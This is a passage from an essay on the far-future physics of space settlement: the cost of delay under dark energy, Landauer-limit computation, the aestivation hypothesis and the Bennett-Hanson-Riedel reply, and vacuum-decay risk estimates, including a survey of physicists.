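Dark energy has a much larger effect on how long the resources last. A collapse in 19 billion years would come while the smallest stars were still burning, and would leave no time to wait for a colder universe. If dark energy vanished, there would be no horizon, which would remove one of the limits that Sandberg and Manheim use to show that achievable value is finite. Ord doubts that this would make usable resources infinite, because most matter may decay before settlers reach it, and in a large enough universe other civilizations would eventually claim the rest. But he thinks settlers might get unlimited computation from a finite amount of energy by using it ever more slowly.

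### What a century is worth

In the simple model of the first section, a delay of *d* years multiplies the value of the future by 1 − *d*/*L*. Ord's rate makes *L* about 5 billion years. A century's delay then costs

100 ÷ 5,000,000,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁸,

or 2 parts in 100 million. The delay pays for itself if it raises the chance of survival by a larger fraction than this. If the chance is 50%, it only has to rise to 50.000001%. An increase of a full percentage point, when survival is otherwise almost certain, would justify waiting 50 million years, which makes Bostrom's "over 10 million years" look cautious.

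A delay could have benefits other than safety. Ord points out that waiting a year is also worthwhile if it improves the quality of what settlers do in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion, or if it makes their ships faster by the same fraction. A third of that increase in speed would be enough, since the volume the ships can reach grows with the cube of their speed.

Stars also use up their fuel while people wait, and this was the loss Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind. Ord considers it minor if a civilization can use other sources of energy. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. A civilization that depended on starlight would lose more by waiting, but stars burn for billions or even trillions of years.

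The calculation doesn't show that waiting is safe. If a civilization runs a one-in-a-million risk of extinction each year until it spreads to other stars, that risk reduces the expected value of the future 5,000 times as much per year as the loss of galaxies does. A good argument for haste would therefore have to rest on dangers that last as long as the delay does. Those dangers should be counted in the probability of survival, and cosmology provides little evidence about them.

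### How wrong the physics would have to be

Suppose a century of extra care raises the chance of survival by one part in 1,000. Haste would be better only if the stock shrank by more than that in a century, or one part in 100,000 a year, which is 50,000 times Ord's rate. By the 3/*r* rule, the edge of the affectable universe would have to be 300,000 light-years away. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would already be out of reach at 2.5 million light-years. Nothing in the dispute over DESI's data suggests an error of that size, since the table's rates for cases with a finite stock differ by less than half.

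If the improvement in safety were smaller, a smaller error would reverse the conclusion. If a century of care raised the chance of survival by only one part in a million, a rate 50 times Ord's would be enough. If it raised the chance by less than 2 parts in 100 million, haste would be better even if current physics is right.

Christiano (2013), in the post *Astronomical waste*, reached a similar conclusion without a model of dark energy. He argued that because the universe is at least 10 billion years old, its accessible value can't be falling by more than about one part in 10 billion a year. If a steady process had removed one part in 100,000 of the universe's resources every year for 10 billion years, only about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them would remain, which is effectively nothing, yet astronomers can see billions of galaxies full of stars.

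The bound is approximate, and Ord's rate is nearly twice as high, but this matters little because justifying haste would take a rate tens of thousands of times higher. Dark energy that changes over time would hardly affect the bound either. *A DESI universe with time-dependent dark energy is 119 Myr younger* (2025) calculates that such a universe would be 51 to 191 million years younger than the standard 13.8 billion years, a difference of less than 1.5%, depending on which supernova catalogue is combined with DESI's data.

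Christiano's argument is weaker against losses that began recently or will begin suddenly, because they leave no trace in the past 10 billion years. Survival so far is also weaker evidence than it seems, because no one could measure the age of a universe that had already lost everything. The argument is fairly good at ruling out a fast, steady loss that physicists have overlooked, which is the kind of error that would make the ordinary delay calculation badly wrong.

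### When value grows faster than resources

All these calculations assume that twice the resources produce twice the value. Changing this assumption can reverse the result even if the physics is right.

If value grows with the *k*th power of resources, a short delay loses *k* times as much value as it would if value were proportional to resources. With *k* = 2, doubling the resources makes the future four times as good, and a century's delay loses 4 parts in 100 million instead of 2. A moderate increase in *k* is not enough for a century's delay to outweigh an improvement in survival of one part in 1,000, because *k* would have to be about 50,000. If extra resources add less and less value, *k* is below 1 and delay loses less than Ord's figure suggests.

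If value grew exponentially, doubling with each extra second of expansion, someone who maximizes expected value would accept almost a 50% risk of extinction to start one second earlier. This is because half the chance of twice the value is worth the same. To start ten seconds earlier, they would accept a risk of 99.9%, since the future would be 1,024 times as valuable. If value is instead proportional to volume, the largest risk worth taking to start one second earlier is about 6 in 10¹⁸. The speed of light and the expansion of space are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed link between resources and value.

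Ordinary goods, such as lives or computations, don't produce such a link, because they grow only in proportion to the matter within reach. A number stored in a computer's memory could grow that fast, but hardly anyone thinks a bigger number makes the world better.

A view that hardly anyone accepts can still dominate an expected-value calculation if its probability is above zero. Suppose someone gives a one-in-a-billion probability to the view that value doubles every second, and otherwise takes value to be proportional to resources. Suppose also that both views assign the same value to a future without a head start. On the doubling view, starting 100 seconds earlier multiplies the value of the future by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Even after multiplying by one in a billion, the expected value grows by a factor of about 10²¹, so almost any risk of extinction seems worth taking to gain those 100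 seconds. The exact factor depends on the assumption that the two views agree about a future without a head start, but no plausible alternative would offset the doubling for long.

Such speculation can favour caution just as easily. If time travel were possible, a civilization that survived long enough to discover it could begin its expansion near the start of the universe. Its affectable universe would then have a radius of nearly 63 billion light-years and more than 50 times the present volume, and a delay before the discovery would not shrink it. If value also doubled with every second of expansion, the billions of extra years would add vastly more value than a head start of 100 seconds, so safety would again take priority over speed.

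## Reversible computation and the argument for waiting

The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls as the universe cools, so a civilization could apparently do more computation with the same energy by waiting. In 2017, three researchers concluded that an advanced civilization should gather resources early and then go dormant, because those resources could support up to 10³⁰ times as much computation in a much colder universe. Two years later, three other researchers showed that this argument misapplies ordinary thermodynamics.

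### The price of erasing a bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 how much heat this must release:

1. A system that could be in any of *W* equally likely arrangements has an entropy of *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A bit of unknown value has two possible arrangements, so its entropy is *k* ln 2. After erasure it has only one, and its entropy is zero.
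2. Total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2.
3. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain entropy *Q*/*T* when they absorb heat *Q*, so *Q* must be at least *kT* ln 2.
4. Energy is conserved, so whoever erases the bit must supply this much work.

The radiation left over from the early universe now has a temperature of about 3 kelvin. With *k* = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, erasing a bit at that temperature costs

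1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 3 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules.

The background radiation's temperature halves each time distances in the universe double. If dark energy is constant, however, the cosmological horizon gives off faint radiation of its own, at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and nothing cools below that temperature without using energy. The background radiation will reach this floor after about a hundred doublings, or somewhat more than a trillion years. Erasing a bit will then take 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so a joule will be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it is today.

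### Why reversible computers still have to erase

Most steps in a computation don't have to erase anything. In an example from Works in Progress' *computers of the future*, an ordinary computer adds 3 and 5, keeps the 8 and erases the inputs. Nobody could recover them from the answer, because 2 + 6 also gives 8. A reversible computer keeps enough information to work backwards. It computes the sum, copies the answer and then runs the calculation in reverse, which returns its working memory to the original state without erasing it. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run this way.

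A reversible computer must still erase some bits, and erasing each one takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy. It needs blank memory to hold the copied answer. It must also correct errors, which arise when heat or quantum tunnelling flips a bit. Running the program backwards doesn't undo these errors, because they are random and the program has no record of them. An error-correcting code can find the wrong bit and restore it by moving the error to a spare bit, but the spare bits eventually fill up and need erasing.

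Cold, heavy storage makes errors rarer but does not eliminate them. Over roughly 10⁶⁵ years, even solid matter flows like a liquid as its atoms tunnel past one another. If each erasure uses some minimum amount of energy, a civilization with a finite store of energy can perform only a finite number of the erasures needed to correct errors.

### Dyson's endless computation

The physicist Freeman Dyson believed that the energy needed for each thought could fall fast enough for a finite supply to last forever. In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) considered a universe that expands without accelerating and so has no temperature floor. He assumed that engineers could rebuild a living thing to run at any temperature, with its thoughts slowed in proportion. At half the temperature, each thought takes half the energy and twice as long, so the power it needs falls to a quarter. But its ability to radiate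 waste heat falls to an eighth, so below some temperature it would produce heat faster than it could get rid of it.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. A society would spend a shrinking share of its time awake and go on radiating heat while it slept. Suppose this share is proportional to its temperature, and the temperature falls with time as *t*⁻ᵖ. Then

total thought = ∫ *t*⁻²ᵖ d*t*, and total energy = ∫ *t*⁻³ᵖ d*t*,

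apart from constant factors. Such an integral over unlimited time is infinite if the exponent is 1 or less and finite if it is greater. With *p* = 3/8 the exponents are 3/4 and 9/8, which gives infinite thought for finite energy. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present humanity could last forever on the energy that the Sun radiates in a matter of hours.

After astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, Krauss and Starkman raised several objections to Dyson's plan in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. If dark energy is constant, there is a lowest temperature, so each thought requires a minimum amount of energy and a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts. They argued that the plan fails even without this limit, because a hibernating civilization needs an alarm clock to wake it, and one built from a finite amount of matter uses energy and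 will eventually break. They also argued that reversible computing doesn't help, because finite matter means finite memory, so a civilization must sooner or later erase something or repeat thoughts it has already had.

According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson's original scenario doesn't work if cosmic expansion keeps accelerating, but he later argued that analog computers could save its central idea. An analog device stores information in a continuous quantity, such as an angle, instead of in separate bits. This is unlikely to help under constant dark energy, because the limit on distinguishable states that Sandberg and Manheim use applies to analog devices too. If dark energy vanished, the temperature floor would disappear with it, and the dispute would be about alarm clocks and memory. The DESI data therefore bear on only one of the objections to Dyson.

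### A ceiling of 10¹²⁰

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, later put a number on the limit. They imagined a civilization that sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn whatever matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Only matter within half the horizon distance is close enough for its radiation to get back, which leaves an eighth of the volume. The expansion of space stretches the radiation on its way and leaves an eighth of its energy on average. The civilization thus receives about 1/64 of the energy now inside the horizon. Krauss and Starkman put this at 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, and a correction for the matter in today's universe would roughly double it. Dividing the uncorrected figure by the cost of erasing a bit at the temperature floor gives

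3.5 × 10⁶⁷ ÷ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

At one doubling every 18 months, computing power would run into this ceiling within 600 years. Leaving the machines to compute where they are and send back only results would not raise it. They would lose contact with home too soon, and would manage about a sixth as much. Strictly, the ceiling applies to steps that pay the Landauer price. Reversible steps could outnumber them, but how far depends on the error rate, and nobody knows how low engineers could push that. (The physicist Seth Lloyd obtained a similar number, also about 10¹²⁰, for something else, as *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* recounts. His is the amount of information that all the matter in the universe can have processed since the Big Bang.)

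The ceiling of 10¹²⁰ operations is 10³⁵ times Bostrom's 10⁸⁵, and temperature explains most of the difference. At room temperature, 10⁸⁵ erasures would take about 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules. If Bostrom's computers run at about that temperature, the lower temperature behind the ceiling accounts for a factor of 10³². The remaining factor of about 1,000 comes from a larger energy supply, because Krauss and Starkman assume that matter is converted entirely into energy, whereas Bostrom's computers run on starlight. The two figures are compatible because Bostrom's is a lower bound and theirs is an upper bound. At his 10²⁷ operations per life, 10¹²⁰ operations would support 10⁹³ lives. A credence of 1 in 10³⁵ that a civilization could reach the ceiling would add as many expected lives as his whole estimate.

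The ceiling also depends on dark energy staying constant. If dark energy strengthens, the horizon's temperature rises with time, and a civilization does better to compute early. For *w* = −1.2, Krauss and Starkman found that computing where the energy is collected could be better than sending it home by a factor of up to 10¹⁰.

### Sleeping until the universe is cold

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed a strategy based on the fact that erasing information takes less energy as the universe cools. They called it aestivation, after the dormancy of animals in hot summers. A civilization would spread quickly to secure matter before cosmic expansion carried it out of reach, then shut down nearly everything until the universe was cold. They estimated that using the Earth's mass as fuel once the universe reached its minimum temperature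 would allow more computation than using the whole observable universe as fuel today.

They did not expect a civilization to get the full factor of 10³⁰, because computers warm themselves. The table shows how many bits a civilization could erase using the energy in the ordinary matter of one supercluster, about 2 × 10⁶² joules.

| Working temperature | Circumstances | Erasures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 K | Computing today | 6 × 10⁸⁴ |
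| 8 × 10⁻⁶ K | Finishing within 10³³ years, before protons might decay | 10⁹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | Cold enough that tunnelling causes most errors | 10⁹³ |
| 10⁻³⁰ K | Close to the floor | 10¹¹⁵ |

The first row follows from the same energy and the Landauer limit. For the second row, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković print 10⁸⁰, but their power and temperature give 10⁹⁰. They regard the third row as the most realistic, and the background radiation will cool to the temperature in that row in about 270 billion years. In the last row, the civilization would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure to radiate the heat away.

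If this were right, waiting would be worth far more than expanding. Expanding from one supercluster to everything reachable at 99% of the speed of light multiplies the available mass by about 70,000, while waiting for the temperature to fall to 10⁻⁸ kelvin multiplies the number of possible erasures by more than 10⁸. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković added that this larger potential gain makes it more important to reduce existential risk early. But like any increase in resources, it doesn't change the balance between safety and speed.

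The hypothesis also offered an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in a universe old enough to have produced many civilizations. Those civilizations might have spread long ago and now be asleep, with a few machines left to stop latecomers from using up the matter. This would explain the silence only if they arose before us, spread widely, agreed to wait and held their territory, all without leaving visible traces.

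The last requirement is a problem even if waiting is worthwhile. *Hidden universal expansion*, a post announcing the hypothesis, concedes that sleeping civilizations should still have machines collecting intergalactic gas and keeping stars from drifting out of galaxies. Some of this work would be conspicuous. A civilization that took a billion years to move a galaxy out of the way of a collision would give off as much power as 500 trillion suns. Astronomers have seen nothing like this, so any sleeping civilizations nearby must care little about losing gas and stars.

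### Why waiting gains nothing

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Charles Bennett, who showed how to compute reversibly, and his coauthors Hanson and Riedel accept the Landauer limit but deny that it gives a reason to wait. They argue that erasing one bit of memory uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky. Negentropy is the difference between the entropy a system has and the most it could have with the same energy. For example, a hot block beside a cold one has negentropy, but if heat flows between them until they are equally warm, none is left and no engine can run on them.

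To find out where the original argument went wrong, Bennett and colleagues built a model in which it works. The model contains a memory full of random bits, a machine that erases them, an energy source and a sky that grows colder. The energy source is unusual in that it can do a great deal of work but can't absorb entropy. All the entropy from the memory must therefore go into the sky, which takes *kT* ln 2 of energy per bit, where *T* is the sky's temperature. Anyone who waits for the sky to cool can therefore erase more bits with the same energy.

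Real stores of energy can absorb entropy. Take two blocks at temperatures *T*₁ and *T*₂, each of which needs *C* joules to warm by one kelvin. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasing machine and put the entropy from the memory into the colder block. This continues until both reach the average temperature, by which time the machine has erased

*N* = (*C* / *k* ln 2) × ln[(*T*₁ + *T*₂)² / 4*T*₁*T*₂] bits.

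With blocks at 400 and 100 kelvin and *C* = 1,000, that is about 5 × 10²⁵ bits. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula, so the result is the same today as in a trillion years. The blocks still hold all their energy, now at 250 kelvin. If their owner insulates them well, they can run an engine against a colder sky later, so the owner loses nothing by using them early.

Waiting does pay once the blocks have reached the same temperature and only the difference between them and the sky is left to exploit. If *β* is the temperature of a block divided by that of the sky, the block can power

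*N* = (*C* / *k* ln 2) × (*β* − 1 − ln *β*) erasures.

For a block at 250 kelvin, this is about 10³⁰ times greater at the temperature floor than under today's sky. An owner who uses up the temperature difference between the block and the sky at once cools the block to the sky's temperature and gets almost nothing afterwards. Each later drop in the sky's temperature yields erasures in proportion to the square of the drop. Halving the size of the steps doubles their number but quarters the yield of each, so the total halves. If the owner uses every difference as soon as it appears, the total from these later steps shrinks to zero.

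So a civilization has a reason to wait only after it controls all the matter it can reach and the differences in temperature and composition within that matter are used up. Today's universe is far from this state, because hot stars still shine into cold space and there is still hydrogen left to fuse. Bennett and colleagues add that even then a civilization could postpone the wait by building large insulated containers and trapping some of the background radiation. It would keep control of any entropy it put into the trapped radiation, so it could later reverse the process. On this view, the cooling of the sky is a reason to take control of more matter, including matter otherwise too inert to be useful.

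They also dispute the claim that cooling a computer wastes resources. Refrigeration uses negentropy, but an ideal refrigerator recovers it when the computer warms up again. A civilization has reason to cool its computers, because cold computers make fewer errors, but it need not wait for the universe to cool them. Hanson writes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that there is no "penalty for early withdrawal" of negentropy. He does see an advantage in running computers slowly, because the negentropy lost to friction in each step is roughly inversely proportional to the time the step takes. But a civilization that wants to run its computers slowly should start as soon as possible.

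Even a civilization that had to send its heat into something outside its control would not need to wait for the background radiation to cool. The largest black holes are already far colder than that radiation, as Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković mention in a footnote. One with the mass of a billion suns has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin and could in principle serve as a heat sink now.

Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized his argument fairly, and the original authors answered questions about the model by email, but neither means that they accepted the criticism. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their own analysis that could undermine both sides' calculations, including the limits of insulation and the finite amount of radiation within reach. Poor insulation would let heat escape into a warm sky, which would reduce the later gain. It would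 also harm a sleeping civilization, because its stores would leak while it waited.

The reply didn't depend on any new discovery. The second law of thermodynamics dates from the nineteenth century, and the 2017 paper cites both Landauer's result and Bennett's work on reversible computing. A survey of undiscovered physics would not have revealed the mistake, because the paper made it in reasoning from known laws to a conclusion about what to do. Estimates of the far future therefore carry model uncertainty, the possibility that a calculation is wrong even if the physics behind it is right.

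On Bennett and colleagues' account, a civilization that computes early and keeps its heat contained can still collect the 10³⁰-fold gain from the cold later. The size of that gain therefore doesn't make waiting the better bet for someone who is nearly sure they are right. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that they are wrong and early use forfeits everything, computing early lowers the expected total by one part in a billion. At Ord's rate, putting off settlement for five years lowers it by the same fraction.

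## Vacuum decay and the argument against unrestricted space settlement

Spreading to other stars protects a civilization against most disasters, because an asteroid or a war on one planet leaves the others intact. Vacuum decay is an exception, since it could spread from one settlement to the others at nearly the speed of light. Physicists calculate that vacuum decay is extremely unlikely to happen by itself, but they disagree about whether a very advanced civilization could cause it. If one could, every independent settlement would add another chance of somebody doing so.

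### Bubbles and critical size

The 2026 essay *Destroying the universe* compares a metastable vacuum to a fizzy drink in a newly opened bottle. The carbon dioxide would have less energy as a gas, but it can't all escape at once, because every bubble needs a surface and making a surface costs energy. The same competition decides the fate of a bubble of lower-energy vacuum. If its wall costs energy *σ* per unit of area and the change of vacuum releases *ε* per unit of volume, a bubble of radius *R* has energy

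*E* = 4π*R*²*σ* − (4/3)π*R*³*ε*.

This rises until *R* = 2*σ*/*ε* and then falls. A bubble below that critical radius loses energy by shrinking, so it vanishes. A larger one loses energy by growing, so it expands, and the energy it releases soon drives its wall to almost the speed of light. (The formula assumes a thin wall. The bubbles that matter in practice would have thick ones, but they too have a critical size.)

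Quantum mechanics allows a bubble to form without anyone supplying energy. At *R* = 3*σ*/*ε*, the energy needed to form the wall equals the energy released, so the bubble has no net energy and can form by tunnelling, a random jump through an energy barrier. Tunnelling is rarer when the barrier is higher and wider. Nothing would survive inside the bubble. Particles would have different masses there, which would rule out chemistry, and the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated in 1980 that the interior would probably collapse under its own gravity.

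### Why the present vacuum may be metastable

The evidence for metastability comes from the Higgs field, which fills all of space and gives other particles their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares the field to a boulder at the bottom of a valley. The field is metastable if there is a deeper valley beyond the next hill.

The Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, implies that the Higgs field has a state with lower energy than its present one. Physicists measure the field's strength in GeV, a unit they also use for energy and mass. A proton has a mass of about 1 GeV, and the field has a strength of 246 GeV in empty space. When physicists extrapolate the theory, they find that the field's energy falls below its present level at strengths above about 10¹⁰ GeV. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider,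 the most powerful accelerator, reach 1.3 × 10⁴ GeV, so the extrapolation extends to a scale nearly a million times higher.

The result depends mainly on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. *Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026) compares two measurements of it. The first, 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, would have to be wrong by 1.9σ for the vacuum to be stable, and the second, 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV, by 5.1σ. In both cases, the vacuum is stable only if the mass is no more than about 171.1 GeV, which is less than 1% below the measured values. The second measurement is more precise, but it is the value that makes computer simulations of collisions match the data, and physicists are unsure exactly how it relates to the mass in the equations. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) uses the first measurement and concludes that stability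 remains possible.

Measuring the top quark's mass more precisely could settle whether the Standard Model predicts a stable vacuum. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz (2017) calculated in *Scale-invariant Instantons and the Complete Lifetime of the Standard Model* that excluding a stable vacuum at 3σ would require knowing the mass to within 0.25 GeV. Baer and Barger (2026) write in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* that a future electron-positron collider could measure it to within a few hundredths of a GeV. But a better measurement would not show that the Standard Model still holds at 10¹⁰ GeV. Unknown heavy particles could remove the lower-energy state that the vacuum would decay into, or make that decay more likely.

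### Decay without a trigger

If the Standard Model holds, the present vacuum should last about 10¹⁶¹ years, and Andreassen and colleagues are 95% confident that it will last more than 10⁶⁵ years. The chance that a bubble has already reached Earth grows with roughly the fourth power of time, because more time also lets bubbles arrive from farther away. The chance is therefore far smaller than the ratio of the universe's age to the vacuum's lifetime. Scientific American puts it at 1 in 10⁶⁰⁶ based on the 2017 calculation and about 1 in 10⁸⁶⁸ based on a later one that used more precise measurements.

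A change of 262 orders of magnitude in the estimated decay rate has no practical importance. The rate depends exponentially on the height of the barrier, so small changes in measured masses shift it by hundreds of orders of magnitude. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) corrected one part of the calculation by 6% and found a rate a million times higher, which is still only 10⁻⁸⁷¹ per billion years in a cube of space 3 billion light-years on a side.

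The chance that the theory fails at untested energies is far greater than 1 in 10⁸⁶⁸, so model uncertainty accounts for nearly all the remaining risk. Evidence that doesn't depend on the theory is therefore more useful than a more precise calculation based on it.

### What survival so far rules out

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some carry far more energy than any accelerator can supply. Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, concluded that a future accelerator would not set off vacuum decay, because cosmic rays have already collided at much higher energies. Hut, in *Vacuum Stability*, puts the highest energy of these past collisions at 10¹¹ GeV, nearly 8 million times that of the Large Hadron Collider. A later paper by Hut extended the argument to heavy atomic nuclei. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, argues that such collisions have been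 far more common than Hut and Rees assumed, probably by tens of orders of magnitude, because cosmic rays are crowded together near the objects that accelerate them.

This argument has the same gap as Christiano's argument from the age of the universe, since nobody would be here to notice if a collision had destroyed our part of the universe. The physicist Matthew Schwartz told Scientific American that if a calculation implied a high chance of decay by now, new physics would have to stabilize the vacuum, since "Otherwise we wouldn't be here." But Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that even if vacuum decay sterilized a typical region every 10,000 years, any observers would still find no decay in their own past.

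Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date of Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets are older. If catastrophes struck at random once per billion years on average, a planet that formed 5 billion years before Earth would be *e*⁵, or about 150, times as likely to reach the same age. Nearly all observers would then live on early planets, and a date as late as Earth's would be very unlikely. By comparing Earth's date with a model of when planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes occur less than once per 1.1 billion years, and with 95% confidence that they occur less than once per 2.5 billion years.

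This limit is much weaker than 10¹⁶¹ years, but it doesn't depend on the Standard Model. Even a hazard at the 99.9% limit would remove only about 1 part in 11 million of the future's value per century. That is four or five times Ord's figure for the loss of galaxies, but still too little to justify haste. The limit also closes the gap in the cosmic-ray argument. Natural collisions of the relevant kind are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in accelerators, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk from accelerators at no more than 1 in 10¹².

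Neither bound covers events that have never happened naturally. Strumia finds that decay would need about a thousand Higgs particles overlapping in one small region. A collision between two particles almost never produces that arrangement at any energy, and is suppressed about as strongly as spontaneous decay. Cosmic rays are therefore evidence that energetic collisions of a few particles are safe, which theory already suggests. They provide no evidence about deliberately bringing many particles together, because such collisions have never occurred.

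### What 20 physicists thought

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 researchers how likely it is that the vacuum is metastable and, if it is, how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably cause it to decay, on purpose or by accident. Twenty replied, most of whom had published on vacuum decay.

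| Question | Low answers | Middle answers | High answers | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the vacuum metastable? | 7 at 0–10% | 6 at 50% | 7 at 70–95% | 45.6% |
| If so, could technology cause decay? | 11 at 0% | 1 at 10%, 1 at 50% | 5 at 90–100% | 18.8% |

On metastability, the two outer groups mostly agreed about what the Standard Model implies but disagreed about whether to trust it at such high energies. Many of those who answered 50% wrote that nobody can give a firm number because the physics at those energies is unknown, so their answer did not mean they thought the odds were even. One respondent who answered 10% was similarly unsure, and had taken a geometric mean of widely different possibilities.

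On the second question, four of the respondents who answered 0% argued that if anything could cause decay, decay would already have happened, either in the hot early universe or in some natural event since. They overlooked the difference between extreme conditions and unusual arrangements. Laboratories have cooled gases to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, which probably never happened before people did it. The respondents who answered 90% or more argued that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. That goes too far. In an online discussion, one commenter gave the example of a 10¹⁰⁰-kilogram black hole, which breaks no law but which nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

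It is tempting to multiply the two means and conclude that there is a 9% chance that technology could cause vacuum decay. There are several reasons not to:

- The second mean doesn't match the survey's own counts. Five answers of at least 90%, one of 50% and one of 10% add up to at least 510, which gives a mean of at least 25% even if all 13 other respondents said zero.
- Six of the 20 answers to the first question were 50%, and many of these expressed ignorance. Averaging treats them as estimates.
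- The product of two averages can differ greatly from the average of the products. If one expert answers 90% and 0%, and another 10% and 100%, both means are 50% and their product is 25%. But the first expert thinks that technology has no chance of causing decay and the second gives it 10%, so their average is 5%.

The sample is also small and perhaps biased. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared the media would use the results to suggest that current experiments are dangerous, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same worry lowered some of the answers they received. They don't present the results as the view of physicists in general. The survey is better evidence that specialists disagree than for any particular probability.

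### An estimate of 25%

*Destroying the universe* breaks the question into smaller ones and gives a probability for each. It considers whether instability could come from the Higgs field or from quantum gravity, the unknown theory that would unite gravity with quantum mechanics.

| Step | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measured masses imply a metastable Higgs field | 90% | The best measurements fall on that side of the boundary |
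| The extrapolation to high energies holds | 80% | Experiments show no sign of particles that would stabilize the field |
| If so, someone could form a bubble directly | 10% | It takes little energy, but no known method could arrange the particles |
| Tiny black holes make decay likely | 20% | Calculations conflict, and those that find decay still very rare seem more convincing |
| If so, someone could make such black holes | 30% | It might take the resources of a galaxy |
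| Quantum gravity makes the vacuum metastable | 80% | String theory, the best-known candidate, implies a vast number of metastable vacua |
| If so, someone could cause that decay | 20% | A guess, since the theory is unknown |

For the Higgs field, 90% × 80% is about 70%. The two ways of causing decay have chances of 10% and 20% × 30% = 6%, or about 16% together, and 70% × 16% gives about 11%. For quantum gravity, 80% × 20% is 16%. If the two sources are independent, the chance that at least one would work is

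1 − (1 − 0.11) × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 25%.

The same method gives a 94% chance that the vacuum is metastable in one way or the other, which the essay rounds to 90%. According to the essay, metastability is very likely, but deliberately triggering decay is probably impossible even for a civilization with a galaxy's resources, and very unlikely to succeed with only the solar system's.

The steps are useful because they separate questions that physicists can answer from those they can't. Theory should eventually settle the dispute about black holes, and a collider could improve the measurement of the top-quark mass. Even if both results were reassuring and eliminated the risk from the Higgs field, 16 of the 25 percentage points would remain, because they come from multiplying two judgements about a theory that physicists don't have. If the chance of causing decay through quantum gravity were 2% instead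 of 20%, the total would fall to about 12%.

The assumption of independence is also questionable, since a civilization able to produce the conditions for one kind of decay might well be able to produce those for the other. If anyone who could cause the less likely kind could also cause the more likely kind, the total would be 16%. The estimate implies a chance of about 27% that someone could cause decay if the vacuum is metastable, which is close to the corrected mean of the survey. This agreement is weak support, because almost none of the physicists gave an answer near 27%.

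### Many settlements and one universe

A few months earlier, Jordan Stone, who led the survey, had argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that space settlement makes this kind of disaster almost inevitable. He uses the term "galactic existential risk" for a danger that could destroy a civilization of any size. Spreading out gives no protection against such a danger and multiplies the number of people who could start it.

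The argument relies on the arithmetic of repeated small chances. If each of *n* independent settlements has a probability *p* of causing the disaster in a given period, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose the galaxy has 100 million settled star systems, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing vacuum decay per century. Each system would seem extremely safe on its own, but the chance of disaster across all of them is about 10% in the first century, 63% within 1,000 years and more than 99% within 5,000.

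Stone thinks the most likely motive would be to end suffering on an astronomical scale. He lists ten galactic risks, including self-replicating machines built to destroy life, hostile superintelligence and war with aliens, and assumes that he has missed more than half of those that exist. He gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible and a 100% chance of ending a galactic civilization if it happened. He argues that preventing such disasters would require a system of government that travels with or ahead of the settlers, resists every attempt to overthrow it, and knows and watches every route to catastrophe. He compares these requirements to a description of God, and suggests that people may need a superintelligence before they settle other stars.

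Repeated chances add up in this way only if *p* is above zero. Whether decay can be caused at all depends on physics that is the same for every settlement. If it can't, 100 million settlements are as safe from it as one. On the essay's estimate, there is a 75% chance that decay can't be caused. The calculation of near-certain disaster therefore applies only within the other 25%, so vacuum decay could remove at most about a quarter of the expected value of the future, however many settlements there are.

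A 25% risk of losing nearly everything through unrestricted settlement would still far outweigh the loss from delay. At Ord's rate, waiting 1,000 years before settlement puts 2 parts in 10 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. At a 25% risk, the wait is worthwhile if it removes even a millionth of that risk. At a 1% risk, it has to remove 1 part in 50,000. The case for some care before settlement therefore doesn't depend on choosing between the survey and the essay, though it does depend on the wait being safe in other respects and on people using it to reduce the risk.

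### Defences and monitors

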